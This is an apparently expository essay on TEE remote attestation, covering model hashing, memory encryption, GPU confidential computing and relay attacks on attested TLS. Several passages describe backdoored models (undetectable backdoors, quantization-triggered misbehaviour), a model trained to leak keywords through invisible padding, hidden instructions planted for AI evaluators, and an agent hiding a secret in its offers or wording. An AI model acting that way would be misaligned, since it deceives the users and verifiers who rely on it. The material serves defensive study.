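Meta fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four and left eight of lower severity open. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the TEE model, and expects the same problems in other deployments. The auditors had Meta's source code and access to its machines. A rival inspecting only the published binaries would have had a much harder time finding the same flaws.

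### How two models can share a hash

SHA-256's collision resistance covers only the bytes that are hashed. If the hashing scheme omits information that affects the model, two different models can have the same hash.

Hess and colleagues found such a scheme in Private Processing. For a folder of weights or prompts, it hashed each file's contents, ordered these hashes by file name, and hashed the result without including the names. Suppose a folder contains *long.txt* with the text "LONG PROMPT" and *short.txt* with "SHORT PROMPT". If an engineer renames the first file *ignored.txt* and the second *long.txt*, the contents stay in the same order and the hash doesn't change, but the program now uses the short prompt for long conversations. The same kind of renaming could replace the approved weights with different ones. The audit's summary lists this problem as resolved, while its detailed review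 lists it as unresolved. Meta replied that these private files cannot bring unmeasured code into the TEE, but a swapped prompt or model can change the system's behaviour without any new code.

Leaving out the layout of the numbers is just as dangerous. The four weights 1, 2, 3, 4 form a 2×2 matrix that turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3) if they are read row by row, but into (1, 2) if they are read column by column. The bytes and their hash are the same either way. Gloria Z warns that a developer might leave out this kind of information to hide a model's architecture.

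She also warns against hashing too early in the loading process. Operators often round weights to save memory (quantisation). If a weight is 0.26 and the program rounds to multiples of 0.5, it becomes 0.5. With multiples of 0.6, it becomes 0. A hash taken before the rounding is the same for both resulting models. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly after rounding.

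A sound scheme starts with a list that gives the name, dimensions, number format and hash of every block of weights. The list also includes the rounding settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The hash of this list becomes part of the measurement, and the measured loading program rejects anything not on the list. The file format also matters, because some formats can run code when a program opens the file. Private Processing originally loaded models from one such format, Python's pickle, but Meta has since switched to software that does not accept pickle files.

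### What a correct hash leaves open

Even if the firms have done all this correctly and A knows exactly which program B is running, A may still not know what the program will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose A had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever print A's limit. A could then take any program Q and write a new one that runs Q first and then prints the limit. The new program prints the limit only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so A's checker cannot exist.

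But A does not need a checker that works for every program. A can insist on one program that is simple enough to prove correct, and reject all others. Let a be A's limit and b be B's, both whole numbers. The pricing program outputs "no deal" if b is less than a, and otherwise outputs (a + b)/2, rounded down. In the second case 2a ≤ a + b ≤ 2b, so the price lies between the two limits, and rounding down cannot bring it below a. The program has no loops, so it always finishes. The proof must also account for how computers store numbers. A's limit of 60 million is 6 billion in cents, which is too large for a 32-bit number.

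Larger programs can also be proved correct, but doing so takes a lot of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification, which took about 20 person-years. Linux, which Meta uses inside its TEEs, has tens of millions of lines. So A learns little about the operating system from a proof of the pricing program that runs on it.

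Neural networks are harder still to check. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be the same for a trustworthy model and a treacherous one. The models differ in their billions of weights, and nobody can yet work out a model's behaviour by inspecting those. This difficulty can be fundamental. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights.

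Hess and colleagues describe a way to misuse a correctly measured model in Private Processing. Meta engineers could train it to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever a message contains certain keywords. Encryption hides the reply's text but not its length, so anyone watching the network could tell that the message contained a keyword. Meta considers the risk low and has not fixed it.

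The program may also depend on something outside the TEE. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal assistant that runs in a TEE but sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude model over the internet. The user can verify every byte of the assistant, but the measurement does not cover Claude, and Anthropic receives the prompts.

A program can also change after launch. An attacker who takes over the running kernel can alter files that the chip measured earlier. Meta limits this risk by loading the application only once, when the virtual machine starts, so that a new version requires a restart. This does not help with a language model, whose behaviour depends on every text it reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers applicants who hide instructions to the AI evaluator in white text or document metadata. Its proposed system hashes the original document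 and a cleaned version, and records anything suspicious it finds. An auditor can then see what the model received, though the cleaning may miss some instructions.

Suppose A and B replace the pricing program with a language-model agent that also negotiates the licence's length and territory. They can still recognise the agent as reliably as the pricing program, though the list of components to check is longer. But B could hide a request for A's limit in a draft contract, and A has no proof that the agent would ignore it. A can put a few lines of code around the agent whose behaviour can be proved, for instance to reject any price below 60 million. Keeping the limit secret is harder, because an offer of 84,000,060 would pass that test and its last two digits could reveal the limit, in millions, to B. Rounding all offers to the nearest million would remove those digits, but the agent could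 still hide the number in its choice of words.

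## How the processor isolates and measures a program

A now knows which measurement to expect. But B's hypervisor manages the disk and memory, so it has to load the pricing program. The processor therefore has to hash what the hypervisor actually loaded into memory, and then keep the hypervisor from reading or changing it.

### From power-on to launch

A server runs several programs before it runs any customer's software. According to Gloria Z, the usual order starts with code in the processor's read-only memory, which loads the firmware. The bootloader and the operating system's kernel run next, and on a cloud server the hypervisor runs last.

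In secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next and refuses to start it if the check fails. This helps B keep intruders off the server but does little for A, because the owner of a server can usually choose which signatures it accepts. Measured boot lets any code run but first records its hash where later code cannot erase it, so A can evaluate the record remotely.

A TEE also needs some code that B cannot replace. On AMD's servers, this code runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that has its own boot code and accepts only firmware signed by AMD. Intel's servers use the module for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Intel signs the TDX module, which runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter.

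The launch of a confidential virtual machine then goes roughly as follows:

1. The hypervisor asks the trusted code for a new confidential virtual machine, which gets an encryption key of its own.
2. The hypervisor hands over the starting contents, usually the virtual machine's own firmware, in pages of 4,096 bytes.
3. The trusted code hashes the pages together with their addresses, and the processor encrypts them.
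4. The hypervisor declares the launch complete. The trusted code fixes the measurement and lets the virtual machine run.

If B hands over a doctored page in step 2, the measurement will be wrong. The hash includes the addresses, so B also cannot put the right pages in the wrong places undetected, which an engineer could once do with the files in WhatsApp's Private Processing.

### The measurement chain

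The launch measurement often covers only the first software inside the virtual machine. To record what that software loads later, the TEE has measurement registers that software can extend but never overwrite. Extending a register replaces its value by

new value = H(old value, H(component)).

Suppose the register starts at 0 and the virtual machine loads firmware F, kernel K and pricing program P. The register then goes through three values:

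R₁ = H(0, H(F))
R₂ = H(R₁, H(K))
R₃ = H(R₂, H(P))

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last three digits. The three components have the hashes 314, 159 and 265.

| After loading | Agreed software | Kernel altered (hash 160) | Kernel and program in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
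| First component | 314 | 314 | 314 |
| Second component | 357 | 358 | 463 |
| Third component | 764 | 771 | 400 |

The altered kernel changes the final value, even though the firmware and the pricing program are unchanged. Under the toy rule, B could hide the change by also choosing a program whose hash is 258, since 7 × 358 + 258 = 2,764. With SHA-384, the hash function used in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a program.

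Each stage has to extend the register with the next stage's hash before starting it. A malicious kernel can record a false hash for the program it loads, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before the kernel ran. A therefore has to recognise every component in the chain. If A does not recognise one, it cannot trust any of the later entries.

B usually sends A the list of component hashes along with the signed final value. The list needs no signature because A recomputes the chain from it and checks that the result matches the signed value.

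### Keeping the host out of memory

A hypervisor keeps tables that map each page of a virtual machine to a page in the memory chips. Without further checks, B could change the tables so that the pricing program reads an older or a different page instead of the one it expects. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) prevents this with a second table, which records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and at what address. The processor checks this table and blocks the hypervisor from writing to protected pages. In TDX, the TDX module keeps the mapping for private pages, and the hypervisor must request changes from it.

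If B's software tries to read a private page under TDX, the processor returns zeros. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can read the page's ciphertext, although AMD's newer processors can block such reads.

All these checks take place inside the processor, so encryption is needed to protect data from someone who taps the wires to the memory chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the encryption engine is in the memory controller, on the processor chip, and uses a separate temporary key for each virtual machine. Disks and network cards cannot access the private memory, so to use them the program encrypts its data in software and leaves it in a shared area that the host can read.

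### The TEEs a verifier is likely to meet

A's counterpart may offer any of five common types. Several of the exclusions concern side channels, indirect clues such as timing or power use that can reveal a secret.

| TEE | What it shields | What the measurement covers | Who signs | What the vendor excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application, called an enclave | The enclave's starting code, data and layout | An Intel program in its own enclave, with a key that Intel has certified | Denial of service, many side channels and, on servers, physical tampering with memory |
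| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its starting memory, later stages in four extendable registers, and the TDX module | An Intel program in an SGX enclave | Denial of service and physical replay of old memory contents |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its starting memory | The AMD Secure Processor, with a key that AMD has certified | Denial of service, some side channels and tampering with memory traffic while the machine runs |
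| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a server rented from Amazon | The whole image, with separate hashes for kernel and application | Amazon | A malicious Amazon, whose own hypervisor enforces the isolation |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Its starting memory, later stages in four extendable registers, and the platform's firmware | The chip's security hardware, with a key certified by its supplier | Denial of service and invasive physical attacks; protection against replay depends on the chip |

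SGX (Software Guard Extensions) leaves A with the least to check, because even the operating system stays outside the enclave. It would suit the pricing program, which is a few lines long, but developers have to write or adapt software for SGX. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software, including the programs that serve language models, but it adds a whole operating system to the trusted computing base.

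TDX depends on SGX to sign its reports. An attacker who extracts the signing key from Intel's enclave can forge reports for confidential virtual machines too, without breaking TDX's own isolation. SEV-SNP has no extendable registers for later stages, so its virtual machines need another way to verify them, such as a security chip simulated in software inside the TEE or a starting image that contains the hashes of everything it will load.

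Nitro Enclaves are useful to A only if B rents its server from Amazon. Neither firm then has access to the hardware, but Amazon designs the system, runs it and signs the reports, an arrangement unlikely to satisfy a foreign government. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a design that other companies build into their chips, so A would have to find out who made and certified the chip in B's server.

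B's server must also be new enough to support SEV-SNP or TDX. According to Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, SEV-SNP began with the Milan generation of AMD's EPYC processors and TDX with the fifth generation of Intel's Xeon. A treaty that covered older machines could not rely on either feature on those machines.

### Why server processors gave up freshness

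The first Intel processors with SGX, introduced in 2015, set aside 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves, but programs could use only about 93 of them. Most of the rest held data for checking the memory's contents.

That early design kept a counter v for every 64-byte line of memory and increased it at each write. To store a line P, the processor computed a ciphertext C and a tag:

C = P ⊕ E(address, v)
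tag = MAC(C, address, v)

Here E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and a MAC, or message authentication code, is a short check value that only a holder of the secret key can compute. If an attacker put an old C and its old tag back into memory, the check failed because v had since changed. The counters were also in ordinary memory, so an attacker could have restored an old counter too. The processor therefore protected the counters with a tree of further counters and kept the top of the tree on the chip, where an attacker could not reach it. This guaranteed freshness, meaning that the program reads what it last wrote.

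The tree requires more checks and more space as the memory grows. A tree with eight branches at each node needs 7 levels to cover 128 megabytes and 11 to cover 512 gigabytes. A single read can require a check at each level, although a cache on the chip avoids many of these checks. If the checking data took up the same proportion of memory as in 2015, a server with 512 gigabytes would lose about 140 of them.

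In 2021 Intel brought SGX to servers with several processors and up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory for each, and it dropped both the tree and the counters. TDX and SEV-SNP do without them too. The newer SGX and TDX use a method called AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block as

C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T depends on a second key and the address.

AMD uses a closely related formula that includes the address, so equal data encrypts differently in different places. But the formula contains no counter, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Anyone watching the memory can therefore see when a value returns to an earlier one, and an old ciphertext put back at its old address decrypts without error.

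Suppose the pricing program answers one query and then sets a flag in memory to "used". B installs an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and memory, and copies the encrypted flag before the first query. After the program answers, B puts the old copy back. When the program next fetches the flag, it reads "unused" and answers again. By repeating this, B can narrow down A's limit just as it could with extra copies of the program, and the measurement remains correct throughout.

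Intel states that AES-XTS provides limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. It said this after two research teams used interposers to mount attacks on SGX that could expose attestation keys. Intel does not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities because it never promised protection against them. It advises relying parties to find out how well each platform is physically protected.

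That advice is of little use to A if B keeps the server on its own premises.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

Intel offers two levels of protection against altered memory, and A should know which one B's processor uses.

In logical integrity mode, the processor stores one extra bit with each line of memory to mark whether it belongs to a confidential virtual machine. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the bit changes, and the virtual machine's next read causes an error instead of returning the altered data. This works against software, but someone who controls the wires to the memory can write any bit, including this one.

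Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC computed from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. B can no longer forge a line or move an existing one to another address without guessing the correct MAC, which has a chance of about 1 in 268 million. The mode still doesn't provide freshness, because the MAC doesn't include a counter. If B saves a line with its MAC and later restores both at the same address, the check succeeds.

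Intel says the cryptographic mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores, and that it can help against attacks that redirect memory addresses. The mode cannot help against an interposer that only reads, because the encryption stays deterministic, and Intel does not claim that it does.

### Extending the TEE to a GPU

Large language models run mostly on GPUs, processors that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU has its own memory, which the CPU's memory encryption does not cover. If B's negotiating agent ran on an ordinary GPU, B could read A's messages in the GPU's memory.

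NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, added confidential computing to its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and kept it in the later Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and B300). NVIDIA has published little about how the feature works internally, so Gu and colleagues pieced this together from the company's drivers and patents and from experiments on an H100.

The GPU checks and measures its own firmware, much as a CPU does. NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each chip at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It then signs a report with 64 records, which hold hashes of firmware and configuration settings. Software in the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root key and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of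 them. It also compares the records with reference values from NVIDIA.

These records don't identify the AI model or the program that uses it. Both are in the confidential virtual machine, which only the CPU's measurements can cover, so A needs evidence from both chips. A also needs to know that the software in the virtual machine will not use a GPU that fails the check. A can establish this because the CPU's measurements include that software. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore requires a CPU with TDX or AMD's equivalent. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine also controls the GPU's work, even if the GPU's own protection is sound.

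Data reaches the GPU over a connection that B can tap. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU therefore agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it (44 on an H100). The driver encrypts the data and puts it into a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, checks it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

NVIDIA does provide freshness here. Both ends number the messages on each channel and keep count, so an old message fails the check. A link needs only one counter per direction because messages arrive in order. Main memory would need a counter for every line, because a program can read any line at any time.

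The GPU does not encrypt everything, though. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but much of the information about them was readable, including the pointers that indicate which command comes next. A malicious host could change those pointers to repeat, skip or reorder commands. Transfer times could also reveal the size of the transfers. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. They could not examine the closed software that handles most of the computation.

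An H100 also keeps data unencrypted in its own memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so there are no exposed wires to tap, and Gu and colleagues think opening the package would probably destroy it. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that Blackwell encrypts both this memory and the links between GPUs, but NVIDIA's white paper describes encryption only for the links.

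The white paper also sets a goal that NVIDIA cannot meet alone, which is to prevent interposers on the connection to the GPU and on main memory from leaking data. Main memory belongs to the CPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its protection to the CPU's vendor. Intel says that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against an attacker who uses an interposer.

### Several GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several GPUs that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA's GPUs do this over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper servers can assign eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA includes the switches in the attestation. But the traffic over NVLink is unencrypted, so A would have to trust that B hasn't tapped it.

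Blackwell encrypts that traffic too. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists several for the B200 and B300. It also requires the operator to assign all GPUs in a server to the same virtual machine, but this doesn't limit how many other servers B can keep.

NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA calls it the first TEE to cover a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the chips. Both descriptions come from the company's announcements. If they are right, A could verify a much larger model than before, but would need evidence about far more chips.

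### What GPU protection costs in speed

If protection halved a model's speed, few firms would agree to use it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the effect on performance by running the same work with protection on and off, on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed that the protection is secure.

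| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Text generation on one GPU, software unmodified | 34–39% |
| Text generation on one GPU, software adapted | Usually under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic on the GPU hardly slowed down. Most of the loss on a single GPU came from communication with the CPU, because the encrypted channel added at least about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submitted a piece of work. A language model can need around 180 submissions for each step of text it generates. In a test program that submitted them one by one, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on, which works out at an added delay of about 20 microseconds per submission. When the CPU submitted the whole step at once, the step took only 4 per cent longer. On a server with all eight GPUs protected,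 the measured delay was 31 microseconds per submission.

Unmodified software also lost time when copying each new piece of text back to the CPU. Normally the GPU computes the next piece during the copy, but with protection on, it had to wait for the copy to finish. A change to the software stopped the copying from delaying the GPU.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink cut the bandwidth between them by 11 to 18 per cent, a loss that software cannot remove. The effect depends on the task. On eight GPUs, throughput fell by about 14 per cent for replies of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for replies of 2,048 tokens, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while they read the prompt. Moving data from the CPU to the GPU was also 15 to 19 times slower, which an operator notices mainly when loading a model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises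 earlier H100 studies that fit this pattern, including one which found that services that often swap models perform worse under protection.

NVIDIA's own test gives similar figures. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance on the B300, but its table shows losses between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, which average 4.9 per cent for short prompts and 2.8 per cent for long ones. Attestation adds no overhead to individual requests, because it normally happens once, when the virtual machine starts.

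For a service that answers questions, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse, but it is a stronger objection for training. If a developer spends $1 billion on computing for one model, a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent would cost it $100 million or more. The developer may well ask whether the evidence is worth that much to the other side.

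## Carrying out an attestation, step by step

A knows the reference hash of the pricing program, and B has a server that can measure what it loads. Their machines now exchange a few messages, and A's software has to stop at the first check that fails. In the vocabulary of RFC 9334, B's TEE is the attester, and A is both verifier and relying party. To judge the evidence, A also needs input from an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser, here the chip maker, vouches that its hardware measures and signs correctly. The reference value provider supplies the expected measurement, which in this deal the two firms worked out together. Under RFC 9334, A's software should treat B's TEE as non-compliant until an attestation result satisfies A's policy.

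### From the nonce to the reserve price

The check then runs as follows:

1. A's software generates a random 256-bit nonce and sends it to the pricing program on B's server.
2. The program, which made a pair of keys when it started, asks the processor for a report and hands over the nonce and a hash of its public key. The processor adds the measurement, the firmware version and the debug setting, and signs the whole. The program sends A the report and the public key.
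3. A's software checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to the chip maker's root key.
4. It looks up every certificate in the chip maker's revocation list, which names the certificates that the maker has withdrawn.
5. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, the measurement with the reference hash, and the key it received with the hash in the report.
6. It rejects the report if debugging is on or the firmware is older than the agreed minimum.
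7. Only now does it encrypt A's reserve price with the program's public key and send it.

A checks the signature first because, without a valid one, B could have made up every other field. A should get the revocation list from the chip maker or check its date, since B could pass on an old copy. Even a current list won't expose a report forged with a stolen key if the maker hasn't yet learned of the theft.

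Here is a shortened report with invented values. It passes every check.

| Field | Value in the report | What A accepts | Fraud that this field exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 8e1f 40b7 … c07a | 8e1f 40b7 … c07a | **Wrong program** |
| Firmware version | 24 | 22 or higher | **Old firmware** |
| Debug setting | Off | Off | **Debug mode** |
| Nonce | 5d20 9ac3 … e91b | 5d20 9ac3 … e91b | **Replayed report** |
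| Hash of the program's public key | c6f2 7714 … 1a3e | The hash of the key A received | A key that B has swapped in |
| Chip identifier | 07aa e5d8 … 93f0 | Any genuine chip, or only listed ones | A different machine, if A has a list |
| Signature | 3b90 … 62fd | Valid under the chip's certificate | A change to any field above |

If B had started a doctored program that logs A's limit, the measurement would be different, for example 41b9 … 77d2. If B had resent Monday's report on Friday, it would contain Monday's nonce.

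Debug mode is easier to overlook. Chip makers provide it so that developers can inspect a TEE while testing software, and it lets the host read the program's memory. In Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the debug setting is not part of the launch measurement. B could therefore start the agreed program with debugging on, and a verifier that compared only the measurement would accept it.

Old firmware can also run the agreed program correctly while leaving a known flaw that lets B read the price. The chip's signing key keeps such firmware from reporting a newer version. According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, AMD's firmware derives this key from secrets in the chip and a version number. A certificate therefore fits only one version, and A's software can compare that version with the one in the report. The minimum version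 will rise whenever the maker repairs a serious flaw, so the contract should say how many days B has to update. If the new minimum applied at once, an honest B would fail the check until its engineers installed the repair.

The private key that matches the program's public key exists only in the memory of one running copy. If B starts a second copy, that copy has a different key and can't decrypt A's message. The program should also accept only one message from A and sign the final price so that A can check that it came from the program.

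In TDX and SEV-SNP, the nonce and the key's hash share a 64-byte field that software inside the TEE can fill with any data. The processor signs the field without interpreting it, so, as Sardar and colleagues point out, a valid report doesn't show how the program generated the key or whether anyone else has a copy. A has to learn that from the program's source code. Even good code can produce a guessable key if the processor supplies poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that let one instruction return insufficiently random values and still signal success.

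The checking software can be wrong too. In August 2026 Cocos AI, an open-source project for running AI workloads in TEEs, disclosed that its verifier could accept an AMD report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing, so a report without a nonce could pass the nonce check. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a similar fault in an open-source verifier for security chips. A's engineers should therefore test their software on reports that ought to fail, first with one wrong field in each and then with one field missing.

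### Letting someone else appraise the report

Few firms know the report formats of several chip makers. According to one draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself. Instead, A can hire a specialist verifier, and Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

In the background-check model, B sends its report to A, and A forwards it to the verifier to check. In the passport model, B takes its report to the verifier first, gets a signed result, and shows it to A and anyone else who asks. A then needs to trust only the verifier's signature, whatever chip B uses.

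A also learns less about B's server under the passport model. That can matter to B, because a report listing firmware versions would help an attacker choose a weakness to exploit. Two rival states might prefer the passport model for this reason, provided they can find a verifier that both accept. Before relying on the verifier, A can ask it to attest its own software, which at least shows A which rules the verifier applies.

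### Releasing secrets after the check

The last step of A's procedure, sending the price only after everything has passed, is called conditional release. Larger systems usually apply it to a decryption key. A data owner stores encrypted data on the other party's machine, and a key service sends the key only to a program that has passed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that puts an encrypted machine-learning model into the devices it sells. Customers can use the model only through the protected environment.

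A can't take a secret back once the program has decrypted it. From then on, the secret's handling depends only on the program, which is a reason to keep the program small. In the API router built by Xie and colleagues, only one component holds the user's request in readable form, and it forwards the text unchanged. If that component reformatted requests, attestation would show that the reformatting code had run, but not that the model provider had received what the user wrote.

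ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants providers to let customers attest the entire trusted computing base and to work on open protocols for attestation and delivering secrets. Without such protocols, A might need different software for each counterpart.

### Two agents that check each other

So far only B has had to prove anything. Suppose A also runs a negotiating agent in a TEE, and B will reveal its limit only to that agent. In mutual attestation, each agent sends the other a nonce, returns a report that contains the nonce it received and its own public key, and checks the report it gets. Neither sends a secret until its own check has passed.

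One side has to show its evidence first. Birkholz and colleagues note that this evidence must normally be safe to show to a party that has not yet proved anything. If A worries that its firmware version would help an attacker, A can ask B to go first or can present a passport from a neutral verifier instead.

If A's agent contains the reference hash of B's agent, and B's contains the hash of A's, neither firm can finish its program, because each hash depends on the other. The simplest solution is for both firms to run the same program. The program can request a report on itself, read its own measurement there, and accept a counterpart only if the two measurements are equal. Attestation thus gives the matching program from Tennenholtz's game a way to check that the code it compares is the code that runs, which the theoretical version lacked.

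If the agents differ, each firm can leave the expected hash out of the code and load it as a setting after launch. The agent then includes a hash of that setting in its report. Otherwise B could secretly configure its agent to accept any counterpart.

Usama and Peg (2026) presented an open-source implementation that supports mutual attestation. *PRA-TLS* (2026) covers attestation of the client's application, which most systems leave unchecked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which adds attestation to existing services without changing their code. Its tests on a confidential virtual machine from the chip maker Hygon include mutual attestation.

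### Why a report has to be renewed

*SoK* (2025), a study of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes attestation as a way for a workload's owner to verify its initial state. A new nonce ensures that the signature is new, but the measurement was taken at launch and may be old. Suppose B's program started at 6:00, A sent its nonce at 12:00, and A finished checking the report two seconds later. The signature is then at most two seconds old, but the measurement is six hours old.

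Birkholz and colleagues turn this into a rule that the time since A sent the nonce, plus the time between measuring and signing, must be below a limit A chooses. With a limit of one hour, A would reject the report above. But A has to rely on the attester for the time between measuring and signing, and many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

By asking for a new report every hour, A can catch some changes. If B has restarted the server with another program, the measurement will be different. The check will also fail if the chip maker has revoked the chip's certificate since the last check, or if A has raised the minimum firmware version above the one the chip runs. On a TEE with extendable registers, a new report also covers whatever the software has recorded since launch. But an attacker who takes over the running kernel can record nothing, and the launch measurement will still be correct.

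A restart removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory, so A may also want to limit how long a program can run. The architecture document mentions a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that reboots a device unless it keeps receiving fresh proof that the device is healthy. In a long agreement, A could get much the same effect by releasing keys that expire after a day and requiring a report from a newly started program before releasing each one.

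One report is enough for the licence deal, which is over in seconds, but a treaty that runs for years needs thousands. The contract or treaty has to specify what happens if a report doesn't arrive, because B might have cheated or its network might have failed.

### When the report comes from another machine

A's software normally reaches B's server through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange public values and use them to derive a shared secret. An eavesdropper can't compute that secret, but an attacker who intercepts the connection could run one handshake with A and another with B. In ordinary TLS, the server prevents this by signing the handshake with a key that a certificate ties to the server's name.

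Attested TLS adds a report to the connection so that the client learns which software is at the other end. Engineers can create the report before, during or after the handshake. Intel's widely used version, RA-TLS, creates it before the handshake. A 2024 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference reported that RA-TLS was vulnerable to replay attacks.

An attacker can also exploit some attestation protocols without replaying an old report. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol that adds freshness. In both, the server sends its report in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If the attacker has broken into that machine, the check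 still succeeds and the client sends it the secret. An attacker could use a single compromised TEE against every user of such a protocol.

In a relay attack, an attacker puts an ordinary machine, M, between A and B's genuine server. A sends its nonce to M, which forwards it to the server. The server returns a valid report containing that nonce, and M passes the report to A. If nothing in the report ties it to A's own connection, every check succeeds, even though A's encrypted connection is to M.

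Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested what a report created during the handshake would have to contain to prevent this. They stated the goal as a formula: if the client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and the server issued the same report on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. They then looked for violations with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, assuming the encryption is unbreakable.

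The report can be bound to any of three secrets that a TLS connection produces, which gives three levels of binding. Level 1 binds the report to the shared secret derived from the two public values. Level 2 binds it to the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake. A needs level 3, because it binds the report to the key that encrypts the data A sends afterwards, such as its reserve price.

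| What the report contains | Level reached | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The random number in the client's opening TLS message | None | Meta's private AI service, earlier specification |
| 2. A separate nonce for the attestation | None | |
| 3. The early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | 1 | |
| 4. The server's public key | None | |
| 5. Items 2 and 3 | 1 | |
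| 6. Items 2 and 4 | None | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Items 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | A draft IETF protocol |

All seven methods allow relay attacks. The researchers' own proposal reaches level 2, and the first version of their IETF draft says that level 3 may be impossible during the handshake. The key that encrypts A's data depends on the whole handshake up to the server's final message. The server has to send its report before that message, when the key doesn't exist yet, so the report can't include a value derived from it.

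A report created after the handshake avoids this problem. Both ends can derive a number from the finished connection, and the server includes it in the report. M has one connection with A and another with the genuine server, so the numbers differ and A rejects the report. Usama and Peg add that this leaves the TLS handshake unchanged. A client can also renew the attestation by asking for another report on the same connection, say, an hour later.

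The fix in the first row of the table is only partial. After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta added a nonce to its reports. This stopped attackers from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one from the wrong machine.

### How serious the flaw is

If a report contains only a nonce, M just has to relay messages. Method 6, which most of the affected systems use, is harder to defeat because M also needs the genuine server's private key. CVE-2026-33697, the entry for Cocos AI in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes an attacker who has extracted that key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary of the entry, says that extracting the key takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack, and lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected.

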